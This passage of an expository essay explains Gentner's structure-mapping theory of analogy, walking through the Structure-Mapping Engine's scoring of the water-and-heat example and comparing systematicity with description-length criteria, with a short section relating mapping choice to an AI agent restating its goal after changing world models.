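# Structure-Mapping Theory and Systematicity as a Criterion for Matching Two Domains

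## Two descriptions and the many ways to match them

Structure-mapping theory is an account from cognitive psychology of how people understand analogies. Gentner (1983) set it out in *Structure-Mapping* for comparisons such as "heat is like water" or "the hydrogen atom is like our solar system". According to the theory, people understand such a comparison by matching relations in one domain with relations in the other. The objects need not resemble each other. An electron has little in common with a planet, except that each revolves around something heavier that attracts it.

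Most pairs of domains can be matched in several ways, so the theory also needs a rule for choosing among them. Gentner proposed that people prefer to carry over relations that belong to a connected system, such as a chain of causes, rather than the same number of isolated relations. This preference is called systematicity. Other researchers have proposed different rules. Artificial agents raise the same problem when an agent replaces its model of its surroundings with a better one and has to restate its goal in the new model's terms.

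### Water, heat and coffee

A pipe joins a large beaker of water to a small vial, and water flows from the beaker to the vial. A metal bar joins a cup of warm coffee to an ice cube, and heat flows along the bar. Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989) use this pair of situations in *The Structure-Mapping Engine* to introduce SME, the program that implements Gentner's theory. To understand the second situation by analogy with the first, one has to decide what corresponds to the water. It could be the heat, since water and heat both flow, or the coffee, since water and coffee are both liquids.

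An analogy draws on one domain, the base (the water), to help someone understand another, the target (the heat). A description of a domain consists of objects and statements about them. Predicates are usually written in capitals and objects in lower case. An attribute is a predicate of one thing, as in LIQUID(water). A relation is a predicate that links two or more things, as in FLOW(beaker, vial, water, pipe). A higher-order relation takes whole statements as its arguments. For example, CAUSE[PUSH(a, b), COLLIDE(b, c)] means that a pushing b causes b to collide with c. Expressions such as PRESSURE(beaker) only name a quantity, and Falkenhainer and colleagues call them functions. Their two descriptions contain the following statements, with like predicates side by side.

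| Water flow (base) | Heat flow (target) |
|---|---|
| GREATER[PRESSURE(beaker), PRESSURE(vial)] | GREATER[TEMPERATURE(coffee), TEMPERATURE(ice cube)] |
| GREATER[DIAMETER(beaker), DIAMETER(vial)] | |
| FLOW(beaker, vial, water, pipe) | FLOW(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar) |
| CAUSE[the difference in pressure, the flow of water] | |
| LIQUID(water) | LIQUID(coffee) |
| FLAT-TOP(water) | FLAT-TOP(coffee) |

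The target has no CAUSE statement. It represents the knowledge of a learner who is aware that the coffee is warmer than the ice and that heat flows, but has not yet connected the two facts.

A mapping M is a set of correspondences between the objects and statements of two descriptions, each written b → t for a base item b and its counterpart t. The theory requires every mapping to be structurally consistent, which means that it must be one-to-one, so that no item has two counterparts, and that if it matches two statements, it must also match their arguments, place by place. Gentner and Forbus (2025) illustrate this with "Fido chased Fluffy. Likewise, Fluffy chased Squeaky." Matching the two chases requires Fido → Fluffy and Fluffy → Squeaky. The reader cannot then also match Fluffy with Fluffy, even though they are identical, because Fluffy already has a counterpart. Similarly, when Bach's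 *Analogical Cognition* compares salmon that eat minnows with humans that eat salmon, the salmon in the base correspond to the humans in the target, since both do the eating.

Structural consistency leaves the water example open. SME allows FLOW to match only FLOW, but it lets one function stand in for another, so PRESSURE can correspond to TEMPERATURE. When Falkenhainer and colleagues ran it on the two descriptions, with rules under which shared attributes count, it produced three mappings:

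- beaker → coffee, vial → ice cube, water → heat and pipe → bar, with the difference in pressure matched to the difference in temperature;
- beaker → coffee and vial → ice cube, with the difference in diameter matched to the difference in temperature;
- water → coffee, on the strength of LIQUID and FLAT-TOP.

All three mappings are structurally consistent, but they differ in what they add to the target. Under the pressure mapping, both arguments of the base's CAUSE statement have counterparts in the target, but the statement itself does not, so one can copy it across and conjecture that the temperature difference causes the heat to flow. This conjecture is a candidate inference, which someone still has to check. The diameter and coffee mappings yielded no candidate inferences.

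SME scores the pressure mapping highest, but a plain count of matched items would not always do so. The program happened to leave the FLOW match out of the diameter mapping. As Falkenhainer and colleagues note, the two are compatible, and one can combine them by hand. The enlarged diameter mapping then has the same four object correspondences as the pressure mapping and as many other matched items: one GREATER, one FLOW and two functions. The remaining difference is in the base, where a CAUSE statement connects pressure, but not diameter, to the flow.

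### Isomorphism, partial match and symmetry

An isomorphism is a mapping that gives every object on each side exactly one counterpart, with a relation holding among objects of the base exactly when the corresponding relation holds among their counterparts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) presents isomorphism as the standard behind structural theories of analogy, which rate a mapping by how closely it approaches one. The water and heat descriptions are not isomorphic, because the base contains two differences in size or pressure and the target contains only one difference of any sort. Every mapping between them is therefore a partial match, which leaves some items without a counterpart. Different partial matches leave out different items, so choosing among them requires deciding which omissions matter.

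Ties also arise between mappings that omit nothing. Suppose an old floor plan has three rooms a, b and c, a new plan has three rooms x, y and z, and each plan records only that these are rooms. Then a can match any of the three new rooms, b either of the remaining two, and c the last. This gives 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 mappings, all of which are isomorphisms. In general, with a single attribute and N objects on each side, there are N! mappings, or 3,628,800 for ten objects. Falkenhainer and colleagues describe this as the worst case for their program.

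Relations cut the number down. Put the rooms in a row, so that NEXT-TO holds between a and b and between b and c, and likewise between x and y and between y and z. The middle room must now go to the middle room, and two isomorphisms survive:

a → x, b → y, c → z

a → z, b → y, c → x

If both plans also record which room lies west of which, with a and x at the western ends, only the mapping on the upper line still works. But adding relations does not always rule out mappings. If the rooms in each plan instead form a ring, so that each room is next to both of the others, all six mappings work again. If the ring has one-way doors from a to b to c and back to a, and the new plan has the same pattern, three mappings work.

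These numbers come from the symmetries of the structures. A symmetry, or automorphism, of a structure is a rearrangement of its elements that preserves all its relations. The row has two symmetries, one that leaves every room in place and one that exchanges the two ends. If M is an isomorphism from base to target and σ is a symmetry of the base, then applying σ and then M also gives an isomorphism, and every isomorphism from base to target arises from M in this way. Two structures that match perfectly therefore match in as many ways as either has symmetries: two for the row, three for the ring with one-way doors and six for the plain ring.

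A tie-breaker is a rule for choosing among mappings that satisfy the other requirements equally well. Because the old plan is symmetric, exchanging the ends of the row changes only the names of the rooms, so a rule based only on structure must rate both isomorphisms the same. Separating them requires other information, such as the names, the look of the rooms or what somebody wants to use the plan for. The pressure and diameter mappings are easier to separate because the CAUSE statement attaches to only one of the two quantities, and a structural rule can use that difference.

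Symmetric ties also occur outside toy examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a problem that Schlimm (2008) took from group theory, a branch of algebra. Each domain in the problem has many objects and a single relation. Mappings that preserve the relation are easy to find and are already as systematic as possible, but they pair the objects in different ways. Mathematical domains often have many objects and few relations, whereas the standard examples of structure-mapping theory, such as the solar system and the atom, have few objects and many relations.

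### A goal written for an old model

An agent plans with a world model, also called its ontology, which describes the possible states of its environment and how actions change them. A utility function U assigns each state of the model a number for how good that state is for the agent. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers what happens to U when the agent replaces its model. De Blanc imagines an agent with a model based on classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. In this model, the movement of atoms determines the temperature. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all. U is defined only for states of the old model, and the new model contains none of them. The agent can now predict the results of its actions better, but it has no way to determine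 which results it wants.

To bridge the gap, de Blanc uses a function φ (phi) from new states to old ones. For a new state s, φ(s) is the old state that s counts as, and the agent values s at

U(φ(s)).

In the vocabulary of analogy, the old model is the base and the new model is the target. The function φ runs from target to base, in the opposite direction to M, because the agent's values are defined on the old states. An analogy may leave most of the target unmatched, but φ must cover every new state, because the agent could not rank plans that lead to a state without a value. Where the new model is finer than the old, several new states must map to the same old state, so φ cannot always be one-to-one. De Blanc's method searches for the translation under which each model best reproduces the other's predictions, and it allows φ to map a new state to a probability distribution over several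 old ones.

The agent ranks its actions by the value U(φ(s)) of the states they are likely to produce. Since U is fixed, the choice of φ determines what the agent pursues in a given new model. In the example of three rooms in a row, let the states be the rooms the agent can stand in, and let U(c) = 1 and U(a) = U(b) = 0, so that under the old plan the agent wants to be in room c. With no restriction on φ, there are 3³ = 27 functions from the new rooms to the old. They produce all 2³ = 8 ways of marking each new room as good or worthless, including the case where every room is good and the case where none is. Unless φ is restricted, then, writing the old goal as U(φ(s)) does not rule out any of these markings.

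If φ must be one-to-one, six functions and three goals remain: stand in x, y or z. Each goal comes from two functions that differ only in how they match a and b, which is harmless because U values a and b equally. If φ must also preserve NEXT-TO, two functions and two goals remain, and the goals are at opposite ends of the row.

De Blanc asks that φ depend on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. He also asks that φ be "an isomorphism" whenever the models are isomorphic, but he doesn't say which one to choose if there are several. This ambiguity doesn't arise in his test case, where an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent's two actions, move left and move right, stay the same when the model changes, as do its sensor readings at the two ends, so φ cannot reverse the corridor. Without these constraints, a mapping that reversed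 the corridor would satisfy his requirements equally well, and an agent that adopted it would walk to the wrong end.

A harmless goal does not by itself guarantee a harmless outcome. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a delivery drone that has the goal of setting down a pizza at its destination. If its map labels a highway as the destination, it sets the pizza down in traffic. Levine's example involves a false belief rather than a change of model, but the failure is comparable because the drone's goal relates to the world only through a correspondence between labels and places.

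### Five criteria

Researchers have proposed at least five grounds for choosing a mapping. Gentner uses systematicity, choosing the mapping whose relations form the best-connected system. Under a criterion from information theory, the best mapping is the one that lets both domains be described in the fewest bits of a given code. The psychologist Keith Holyoak puts purpose first, and Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, cites his definition of analogy as "similarity with respect to a goal". The philosopher Mary Hesse accepted an analogical argument only if the feature it carries over is causally related, in the base, to the similarities already known. Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell stressed redescription, in which the concepts that describe the domains change while the match is forming. Their program Copycat works on letter puzzles, such as what ijk should become if abc becomes abd.

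One difference among these views is whether the content of a connection matters. Systematicity depends only on the form of the statements, so a mathematical or spatial connection can support a match as well as a causal one, whereas Hesse's criterion depends on what the connection is. Psychologists still disagree about this, and some argue that causal analogies require their own processes.

They also disagree about the role of the reasoner's purpose, mainly about when it should be considered. Falkenhainer and colleagues accept that a good analogy should be valid and relevant to the reasoner's aims, but they leave both tests to other programs that run after SME has built and scored its mappings. Holyoak and his collaborator Paul Thagard let the reasoner's aims influence which mapping forms.

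Researchers also disagree about whether the descriptions should be fixed before matching begins. SME, as Falkenhainer and colleagues first built it, takes them as given, while Copycat builds and revises them as it works. Bach describes a milder form of revision within structure-mapping theory, in which a person who thinks the sun's heat moves the planets may correct that belief to make the solar system match the atom. Measuring description length raises a related difficulty, because the number of bits depends on the chosen code.

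The criteria must also pass different tests. A theory of how people understand analogies succeeds if it predicts the mappings people choose. An engineer or scientist who relies on an analogy needs candidate inferences that are true. An agent with a new world model needs a φ that preserves its goal, and a mapping could pass either of the other tests without doing that.

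## How structure-mapping theory chooses a match

Gentner's argument for systematicity starts from the similarities that people ignore in an analogy. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to drive something else. Both also tend to be cylindrical, but the analogy doesn't depend on shape, so finding a square battery would not weaken it. The point is clearer with numbers. By most measures 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200, yet "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400" is as good an analogy as "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4", because only the relation "twice as great as" matters in either.

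Gentner used these cases to argue against the idea that two domains make a better analogy the more features they share. The psychologist Amos Tversky had built a model of similarity on that idea, in which shared features strengthen a comparison and unshared features weaken it. Gentner thought the model worked reasonably well for literal comparisons, such as comparing one star system with another, but failed for analogies, where most features neither strengthen nor weaken the comparison.

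### Three rules and the atom

Her theory replaces the count of features with three rules for what to carry from base to target:

- Discard the attributes of objects. The sun is yellow, but the comparison with the atom does not suggest that the nucleus is yellow.
- Try to keep relations between objects. REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun) becomes REVOLVES-AROUND(electron, nucleus).
- When choosing which relations to keep, choose systems of them. If a higher-order relation links R₁(a, b) to R₂(b, c) in the base, carry it over together with both of the relations it links.

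The last rule is the systematicity principle. Gentner's main illustration is the physicist Ernest Rutherford's model of the atom, in which an electron revolves around a nucleus as a planet revolves around the sun. The sun is both more massive and hotter than the planet, and the two facts have the same form:

MORE-MASSIVE-THAN(sun, planet)

HOTTER-THAN(sun, planet)

"More massive than" and "hotter than" are both relations, so the first two rules treat them alike. Yet someone who understands the analogy concludes that the nucleus is more massive than the electron, and nothing about their temperatures. According to Gentner, this is because mass, unlike temperature, belongs to a system in which each relation constrains the others. If the attraction between sun and planet became weaker, the distance between them would grow. If the planet were more massive than the sun, the sun would revolve around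 it.

Equations make the system visible. Let m₁ and a₁ be the mass and acceleration of the sun, m₂ and a₂ those of the planet, R the distance between them, G the gravitational constant and F the force. Then

F = G m₁m₂ / R² = m₁a₁ = m₂a₂.

For the atom, let the same letters stand for the nucleus and the electron, and let q₁ and q₂ be their charges. In suitable units,

F = −q₁q₂ / R² = m₁a₁ = m₂a₂.

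Temperature appears in neither line. Mass appears in both. In the solar system it determines both the strength of the force and how much each body accelerates, but in the atom it determines only the acceleration, because the force depends on the charges. The analogy preserves the link between mass and acceleration. In both systems the lighter body accelerates more, so it revolves around the heavier one. Gentner assumed that a vague sense that force, mass and motion depend on each other is often enough, even if listeners don't know the equations.

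### Why the rule concerns only form

Suppose somebody explains how a warm house loses heat in winter by comparing heat to water. The listener knows two things about vessels of water. One is that the vessel contains water and has a lid:

AND[CONTAIN(vessel, water), ON-TOP-OF(lid, vessel)]

The other is that a full vessel leaks if someone punctures it:

CAUSE{AND[PUNCTURE(vessel), CONTAIN(vessel, water)], FLOW-FROM(water, vessel)}

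If the listener matches water to heat, the vessel to the house and the lid to the roof, either piece of knowledge could be carried over. The lid adds only that the house contains heat and has a roof, whereas the leak explains how the house loses heat, which escapes through openings.

Systematicity favours deeply nested statements, so it selects the leak statement over the lid statement without mentioning causes. Every object has order 0, and a statement's order is one higher than the highest order among its arguments. The lid statement has order 2 and the leak statement has order 3. A rule that favoured causal statements would select the leak statement too, but Gentner rejected this rule as too narrow, because analogies can also convey spatial or mathematical relations. She rejected a rule that favoured whatever knowledge is appropriate, because such a rule is hard to state and some analogies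 convey inappropriate ideas.

Gentner justifies keeping content out of the rule by comparing analogy to language. A reader can work out what "Man bites dog" means from the grammar, even though the event is unlikely, and then decide whether to believe it. Similarly, a listener must be able to work out what an analogy asserts before judging whether it is plausible. If plausibility decided the interpretation from the start, an analogy could never tell anyone something surprising.

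This is a good argument for a stage of interpretation that ignores plausibility, but it does not by itself show that the stage should prefer depth. For that, Gentner also assumes that people usually represent causal knowledge in more deeply nested statements than they use for simple descriptions. Whether this is true depends on how somebody writes the knowledge down. The examples also don't show whether people in general choose this way, which would have to be tested in experiments.

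Researchers have added to the positive reasons for preferring depth over the years. In 1983 Gentner appealed to coherence, arguing that an analogy conveys a body of connected knowledge and that people do not want a mere assortment of facts. Falkenhainer and colleagues added deductive power, and Gentner and Forbus (2025) cite predictive power. The 1989 paper makes the strongest claim, that the mapping with the best structure also supports the most inferences, and that this is no accident because systematicity captures the form of a well-supported argument.

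However deep a system is in the base, it must also have something to match in the target. A person who knows far more about the sun's heat than about its gravity would still ignore the heat when thinking about the atom, because the atom's description contains no thermal system. Falkenhainer and colleagues point out that the choice would reverse if the solar system were used to explain a home heating system. Their water example would change in a similar way if the target were a ball bearing and a marble of equal mass but different specific heat, the amount of heat each needs to become one degree warmer. Diameter would then enter the mapping, because a container's width affects how much water it holds, much as specific heat affects how much heat an object takes up.

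### Water and heat, step by step

The structure-mapping engine (SME) implements the principle as a procedure. The 1989 version has four stages, and the earlier example of the beaker, vial, coffee and ice cube goes through all of them.

**Local matches.** SME first finds pairs of items that could correspond and records each as a match hypothesis. Two attributes or two relations can pair up only if they have the same predicate. Objects can pair up only if they fill corresponding places in statements that have already been paired, so SME does not pair the beaker with the heat. The water description has 14 items (four objects and ten expressions) and the heat description has 10, but SME records only 14 of the 140 possible pairs. The target's GREATER statement pairs with both GREATER statements in the base, which brings in four pairs of functions. FLOW, LIQUID and FLAT-TOP each pair with the same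 predicate in the other description. The remaining five hypotheses pair objects: beaker → coffee, vial → ice cube, water → heat, pipe → bar and water → coffee.

Because a mapping must be one-to-one, some of these hypotheses exclude each other, such as the pressure and diameter matches. SME works out which object correspondences each hypothesis depends on and marks the conflicts. It also discards any hypothesis whose arguments fail to match.

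The program then builds mappings from the top down. It groups each hypothesis that is not an argument of another with everything below it to form a cluster. This example has five clusters, headed by the pressure match, the diameter match, FLOW, LIQUID and FLAT-TOP. SME next joins clusters that fall under the same statement in the base. The pressure difference and the flow are both arguments of CAUSE, so SME combines those two clusters. Finally, it joins any other compatible clusters, which puts LIQUID with FLAT-TOP. This leaves the three mappings described earlier, one for pressure, one for diameter and one that matches water with coffee.

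**Candidate inferences.** For each mapping, SME finds base statements that contain matched items but have no counterpart themselves. It copies each statement and replaces its arguments with their counterparts. In this example, the only such statement is CAUSE, which yields the conjecture that the temperature difference causes heat to flow.

If the target had also lacked its FLOW statement, SME would have copied FLOW as well. It would then have had to invent two objects to replace the heat and the bar, because only the FLOW match pairs the heat with the water and the bar with the pipe. Falkenhainer and colleagues compare such inventions to the ether, which physicists once postulated as a medium for light because every other kind of wave they knew needed one.

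SME copies a statement only if part of it already belongs to the mapping. This rule partly explains why the preferred mapping has the most inferential power. When a matched relation is part of a larger system in the base, SME can copy the unmatched rest of that system, but it has nothing to copy when no statement sits above the relation, as with the difference in diameter. Connectedness therefore affects how many inferences a mapping offers, which is separate from how many are true.

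SME adds up the strengths of the matches in each mapping to get that mapping's structural evaluation score. The pressure mapping scores 5.99, the diameter mapping 3.94 and the coffee mapping 2.44.

Falkenhainer and colleagues also tried dropping the requirement that relations have identical predicates, letting any predicate match almost any other and choosing among mappings by systematicity alone. On the same two descriptions, the program now produced 74 match hypotheses and 26 mappings. Four mappings tied for the top score of 3.71. Two of these extended the pressure mapping and two extended the diameter mapping, so systematicity alone could not separate pressure from diameter in this case. One of the candidate inferences compared the liquidity of the coffee with the diameter of the ice cube. The researchers concluded that requiring identical predicates is important because it keeps the matched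 statements similar in meaning.

### What goes into the score

The 1989 program first gives each match some credit of its own. A match between two relations receives 0.5 for having the same predicate, for instance, and 0.3 for having the same order. Each match then passes 80 per cent of its score down to the matches between its arguments, which pass 80 per cent of theirs down in turn. The authors call this "trickle-down". When a match receives two amounts x and y, SME combines them as

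1 − (1 − x)(1 − y),

so the score of a single match never exceeds 1. FLOW scores 0.79, for example, and passes 0.8 × 0.79 = 0.632 to water → heat. The match between the beaker and the coffee receives support from FLOW, from PRESSURE and also from DIAMETER, even though pressure and diameter are rivals, and reaches 0.932. The program's rules produce the following breakdown of the three totals.

| Matches | Pressure | Diameter | Coffee |
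|---|---|---|---|
| GREATER | 0.650 | 0.650 | |
| Two functions, 0.712 each | 1.424 | 1.424 | |
| beaker → coffee, vial → ice cube, 0.932 each | 1.864 | 1.864 | |
| FLOW | 0.790 | | |
| water → heat, pipe → bar, 0.632 each | 1.264 | | |
| LIQUID and FLAT-TOP, 0.790 each | | | 1.580 |
| water → coffee | | | 0.865 |
| **Total** | **5.99** | **3.94** | **2.44** |

The first three rows are identical for pressure and diameter. Pressure scores higher because of FLOW and the two object matches that come with it. The CAUSE statement adds nothing to the total because it has no counterpart to match. It matters only at the merging stage, where it makes SME attach FLOW to pressure. If one adds FLOW to the diameter mapping by hand, as structural consistency allows, that mapping also scores 5.99. The 1989 score therefore does not measure the connection that makes pressure the better choice, which affects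 the result only through the order in which SME merges its clusters.

Trickle-down has its full effect when the higher-order relation occurs in both domains. In an example with numbers chosen here for convenience, every match between relations starts at 0.1 and every match between objects starts at 0. Each match passes twice its score to the matches between its arguments, amounts from different sources add up, and no score may exceed 1. Suppose first that the base and target share the chain CAUSE[R₁(a, b), R₂(b, c)].

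- CAUSE keeps its starting score of 0.1.
- R₁ and R₂ each have 0.1 of their own and receive 0.2 from CAUSE, which makes 0.3.
- The matches for a and c each receive 0.6 from one relation.
- The match for b receives 0.6 from both relations, and the cap reduces 1.2 to 1.

The total is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 1 = 2.9. Now suppose the domains share three isolated relations instead: R₃(a, b), R₄(b, c) and R₅(a, c). Each relation match stays at 0.1. Each object takes part in two relations and receives 0.2 from each, for a total of 0.4. The mapping's total is 3 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.4 = 1.5. Both mappings match three relations and three objects, so they would tie if we only counted matches.

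The chain outscores the isolated relations for any positive factor, not only 2. With a factor f and no cap, the chain scores 0.1(3 + 6f + 4f²) and the isolated relations score 0.1(3 + 6f), a difference of 0.4f². The chain can still lose to a larger number of isolated relations. With a factor of 2, each further isolated relation between two of the same objects adds 0.5, so six of them, spread evenly over the objects, score 3.0 and overtake the chain. Scored this way, systematicity is a preference that enough unconnected matches can outweigh.

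An earlier matching program by the computer scientist Patrick Winston gave one point to each shared relation, property or class. Falkenhainer and colleagues observe that such a score cannot distinguish a single systematic chain from a large collection of independent facts. A recent attempt to define systematicity has a similar gap. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (Donvito and Lieto, 2026) describes systematicity as a preference for connected structures, but its formula ranks one mapping above another only when the first contains all of the second's relations and more. The formula cannot rank the chain against the three isolated relations, because neither set contains the other.

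Structure-mapping theory does not determine the weights. As of 1989, the authors had not systematically tested how much the results depend on them, although the rankings did not seem very sensitive to the weights in preliminary trials. They used the same set of rules for all their simulations of human judgement so that they could not adjust the program to each example.

SME also reproduces Gentner's verdict on the atom. It finds three mappings between the solar system and the atom:

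- The standard one matches sun with nucleus and planet with electron, and matches the difference in mass with the difference in mass. It scores 6.03.
- The next has the same object correspondences but matches the sun's higher temperature with the nucleus's greater mass. It scores 4.04.
- The last matches the mass of the sun with the mass of the electron, and the mass of the planet with that of the nucleus. It scores 1.87.

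Temperature is a weaker match partly because it is a different function from mass. The more important reason, according to the authors, is that no system in the base that could match the atom includes temperature, so matches such as the one for ATTRACTS do not join the mapping that includes it. The same mechanism attached FLOW to pressure.

### Later versions

Building every possible mapping can take a very long time. *Incremental Structure-Mapping* (Forbus, Ferguson and Gentner, 1994) therefore replaces SME's exhaustive merging of 1989 with a "greedy" procedure that builds only a few mappings. The program starts with the highest-scoring cluster, now called a "kernel", and keeps adding other kernels that are consistent with those it has already accepted.

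The 1989 version needed separate rules for analogy, literal similarity and matches of mere appearance. According to Gentner and Forbus, the current version uses one process for both analogy and overall similarity. They see this as an advantage because children who first compare things that are alike in every respect get better at comparisons based on relations alone, and a single process can reproduce that progress. The requirement that predicates be identical is also looser. Two different relations may now match if they share a more abstract meaning. For example, racing after someone can match repeatedly texting someone because both are ways of pursuing a person.

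According to *Extending SME to handle large-scale cognitive modeling* (Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017), SME can score the structure of its candidate inferences as well as that of its matches. The inference score partially models how plausible people find the inferences. Larger programs that contain SME can also use filters to constrain the mapping.

Gentner and Forbus explain the current version with the same water and heat example, and their account fixes the weakness in the 1989 score. The pressure difference and the flow now form a single kernel, and a kernel's score depends on how many predicates it has and how deep its structure is. The pressure kernel scores 0.98, against 0.02 for diameter and 0.0004 for the match between the two liquids. The scale has changed since 1989, so only the proportions are comparable, but pressure now leads by a much wider margin.

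SME has always aligned the two descriptions before transferring anything from the base to the target, so nobody has to decide in advance which part of the base is relevant. Gentner and Forbus contrast this with programs that first select a structure in one domain and then project it onto the other. A program that aligns first can find a common system that nobody had noticed in either domain, which is perhaps the approach's most attractive feature for anyone who wants to use analogy for discovery.

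### The cost of finding the best match

Finding the best structural match is NP-complete when there are no restrictions on the descriptions. No known method solves such problems quickly on every large input, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The exhaustive version of SME is slowest on flat descriptions that repeat the same predicates. When Falkenhainer and colleagues used SME to compare two baseball leagues, described in long lists of simple facts such as "the catcher is male", it could not finish within hours. On another problem, rewriting the descriptions with more connected structure cut the time from 53 minutes to 34 seconds.

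The authors concluded from such cases that SME runs faster when the knowledge is better organised, and so runs fastest on the kind of descriptions the theory is meant for. They based this on experience with about 40 examples, which does not prove that connected structure always makes the problem easy.

van Rooij, Evans and colleagues (2008), in *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*, took up the question mathematically and used structure mapping as their illustration. Their starting point is that a model which is intractable on unrestricted inputs may become tractable on restricted ones. The difficulty is to identify the restriction that helps. Parameterised complexity theory offers a way to do this. It singles out one feature of the input, with size k, and asks whether some method can solve the problem in a time of at most

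f(k) × (a polynomial in the size of the whole input),

where f may grow as fast as it likes. If such a method exists, the cost explodes only when k is large, and descriptions can be long as long as k stays small.

A small number of objects can make exact matching feasible, whether or not the relations form a deep system. Suppose that all predicates, including functions, must match identically and that no description contains the same statement twice. Once someone fixes which object goes with which, every base statement has at most one possible counterpart, and a single pass through the descriptions finds all the matches. With four objects on each side, there are only 4! = 24 complete sets of object correspondences to try, even if each description contains a thousand statements.

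It is hard to guess which other restrictions make matching easier. Wareham, a co-author of the 2008 paper, reports in the lecture slides *How We Think* that researchers had published various conjectures about what does and does not make analogical matching easy, and that the paper proved all of them wrong. Gentner and Forbus accept that tractable special cases exist, citing the same paper, but they chose not to limit SME to those cases. Their greedy version of SME runs in time proportional to n² log n, where n is the size of the input, but it is not guaranteed to find the best match.

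Greedy merging can miss the best mapping. Suppose kernel A scores 3, kernels B and C score 2 each, and A conflicts with both B and C, which are compatible with each other. The greedy procedure takes A first and ends with 3, although B and C together would score 4. More generally, suppose that kernels share no matches, so their scores add up, and that each kernel the program accepts excludes at most d kernels of the best mapping. No excluded kernel can score higher than the one that excluded it, so the greedy result is worth at least 1/d of the best score. For d = 2, it could fall short by almost half. This bound covers the worst case and does not show how far the result typically falls short. The 1994 paper reports no measurement of that either.

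Forbus and colleagues showed that committing early to a mapping can be a mistake. The program in their 1994 paper receives its information piece by piece and normally extends the mapping it already has. They gave it a puzzle with two lists of facts, one about three people and the other about three dogs. In the first list, Steve is smart, Bill is tall and smart, and Tom is tall and timid. In the second, Fido is hungry, Rover is friendly and hungry, and Blackie is friendly and frisky. Steve and Fido must correspond because each has only one attribute, and this match determines the others. When the facts about Steve and Fido came first, the program had to discard its mapping and start again 1.5 times on average, compared with 3 times when they came last. People also took about twice as long when those facts came last. A program that could not or did not start again would have kept the wrong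 mapping.

The systematicity principle defines an ideal match, but on large descriptions SME searches for one close to it, so the match it returns may not be the most systematic. SME can still return the ideal match, and this is easy to check by hand for descriptions as small as those of water and heat.

### Neither truth nor usefulness

Falkenhainer and colleagues write that the structural evaluation score reflects the "aesthetics" of a comparison, meaning how good the match is as an analogy, as opposed to a literal comparison or a likeness in appearance. They deny that it measures validity or potential usefulness. A score of 5.99 is not a probability, and the weights behind it do not represent how likely any statement is in either domain. The 1989 score also depends on the size of the descriptions, so comparing the scores of two analogies makes sense only when they share a base or a target.

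The score also doesn't measure how much new knowledge a mapping provides. Falkenhainer's program PHINEAS used SME to learn physics from observations. In one run it received measurements of a hot horseshoe cooling in water, for which it had no theory. It first matched the changes in temperature with the changes in pressure when water flows from a beaker to a vial. It then kept those correspondences fixed and ran SME again to carry over its theory of liquid flow. The second mapping scored only 2.675, because there was hardly any theory of heat to match. Yet its candidate inference was a complete model in which heat flows from the horseshoe to the water at a rate set by the difference in temperature. The model included a conjectured path in place of the pipe, and PHINEAS had to use its other knowledge to find that physical contact could serve as one.

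High-scoring mappings can produce false inferences. The description of the solar system given to SME includes the statement that gravity, which depends on the two masses, causes the sun and the planet to attract each other. The masses and the attraction have counterparts in the atom, but the statement about gravity does not, so SME's rule for candidate inferences copies it into the atom along with the rest of the system, under the same mapping that scored 6.03. The inference belongs to a well-connected system, but it is wrong because the attraction between nucleus and electron comes from their electric charges.

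## Choosing the match with the shortest description

Some computer scientists score analogies in bits, whereas SME's structural evaluation scores have no unit. They use a fixed code to describe the base, the target and whatever connects them, and prefer the match that makes the whole description shortest. Its length includes the rule that the two domains share, the exceptions to the rule and the details it leaves open.

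### Rules, exceptions and bits

A small code for letter strings that Murena (2017) uses for teaching in *From Complexity to Intelligence* illustrates this. Each letter takes 5 bits and the reading direction takes 1, so spelling out fci takes 1 + 3 × 5 = 16 bits. Spelling out abc also takes 16 bits, but describing it as a sequence takes 15: 1 for the direction, 3 for stating that the elements are letters, 4 for the rule that each letter is the successor of the one before, 2 for the length and 5 for the first letter. For the ten letters from a to j, spelling out takes 51 bits and the sequence description about 16.5. Stating a rule takes bits, so it shortens the description only if enough of the data follow it.

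The minimum description length principle turns this into a way of choosing hypotheses. Given data D, choose the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number needed to state the data with its help. This is a two-part code. A crude rule is cheap to state but leaves many exceptions to list. A "rule" that lists every case has no exceptions, but it is about as long as the data.

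The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x, an idealised measure of description length, is the length of the shortest program that prints x on a fixed general-purpose computer. A very short program can print a million repetitions of "ab", but the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list itself. The conditional complexity K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. This is the useful quantity for analogy because it measures how much of the target remains to be described once the base is known.

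Code lengths also correspond to probabilities. An efficient code gives short names to common things, and something with probability P gets −log₂ P bits, so a concept with probability 1/8 costs 3 bits. Cornuejols (1996), in *Analogy as Minimization of Description Length*, uses this to connect the principle with Bayes' rule. Taking logarithms of the rule gives

−log₂ P(H | D) = −log₂ P(H) − log₂ P(D | H) + log₂ P(D).

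The last term is the same for every hypothesis, so if the code matches the probabilities, the hypothesis with the shortest total description is also the most probable given the data.

### The cost of an analogy

An analogy involves two sets of data, so it may need two models. In his lectures, Murena derives an analogy's description length from the general principle by splitting H into a model of the base and a model of the target. He describes the target's model using the base's model, and each domain's data using only that domain's model. These restrictions can lengthen the description, so the result is an upper limit on the shortest possible description length.

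Cornuéjols and Ales-Bianchetti (1998), in *Analogy and Induction*, had already proposed a formula of this kind. If b is the base situation, t the target situation, M_B and M_T the models of the two, and f the rule at work in the base, the best analogy minimises

L(M_B) + L(b | M_B) + L(f | M_B) + L(M_T | M_B) + L(t | M_T).

Their example is a letter puzzle: if abc becomes abd, what should iijjkk become? One answer is iijjll, and its costs are as follows.

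- L(M_B) covers the concepts used to view the base, here "a sequence of letters".
- L(b | M_B) covers the details that pick out abc from all such sequences.
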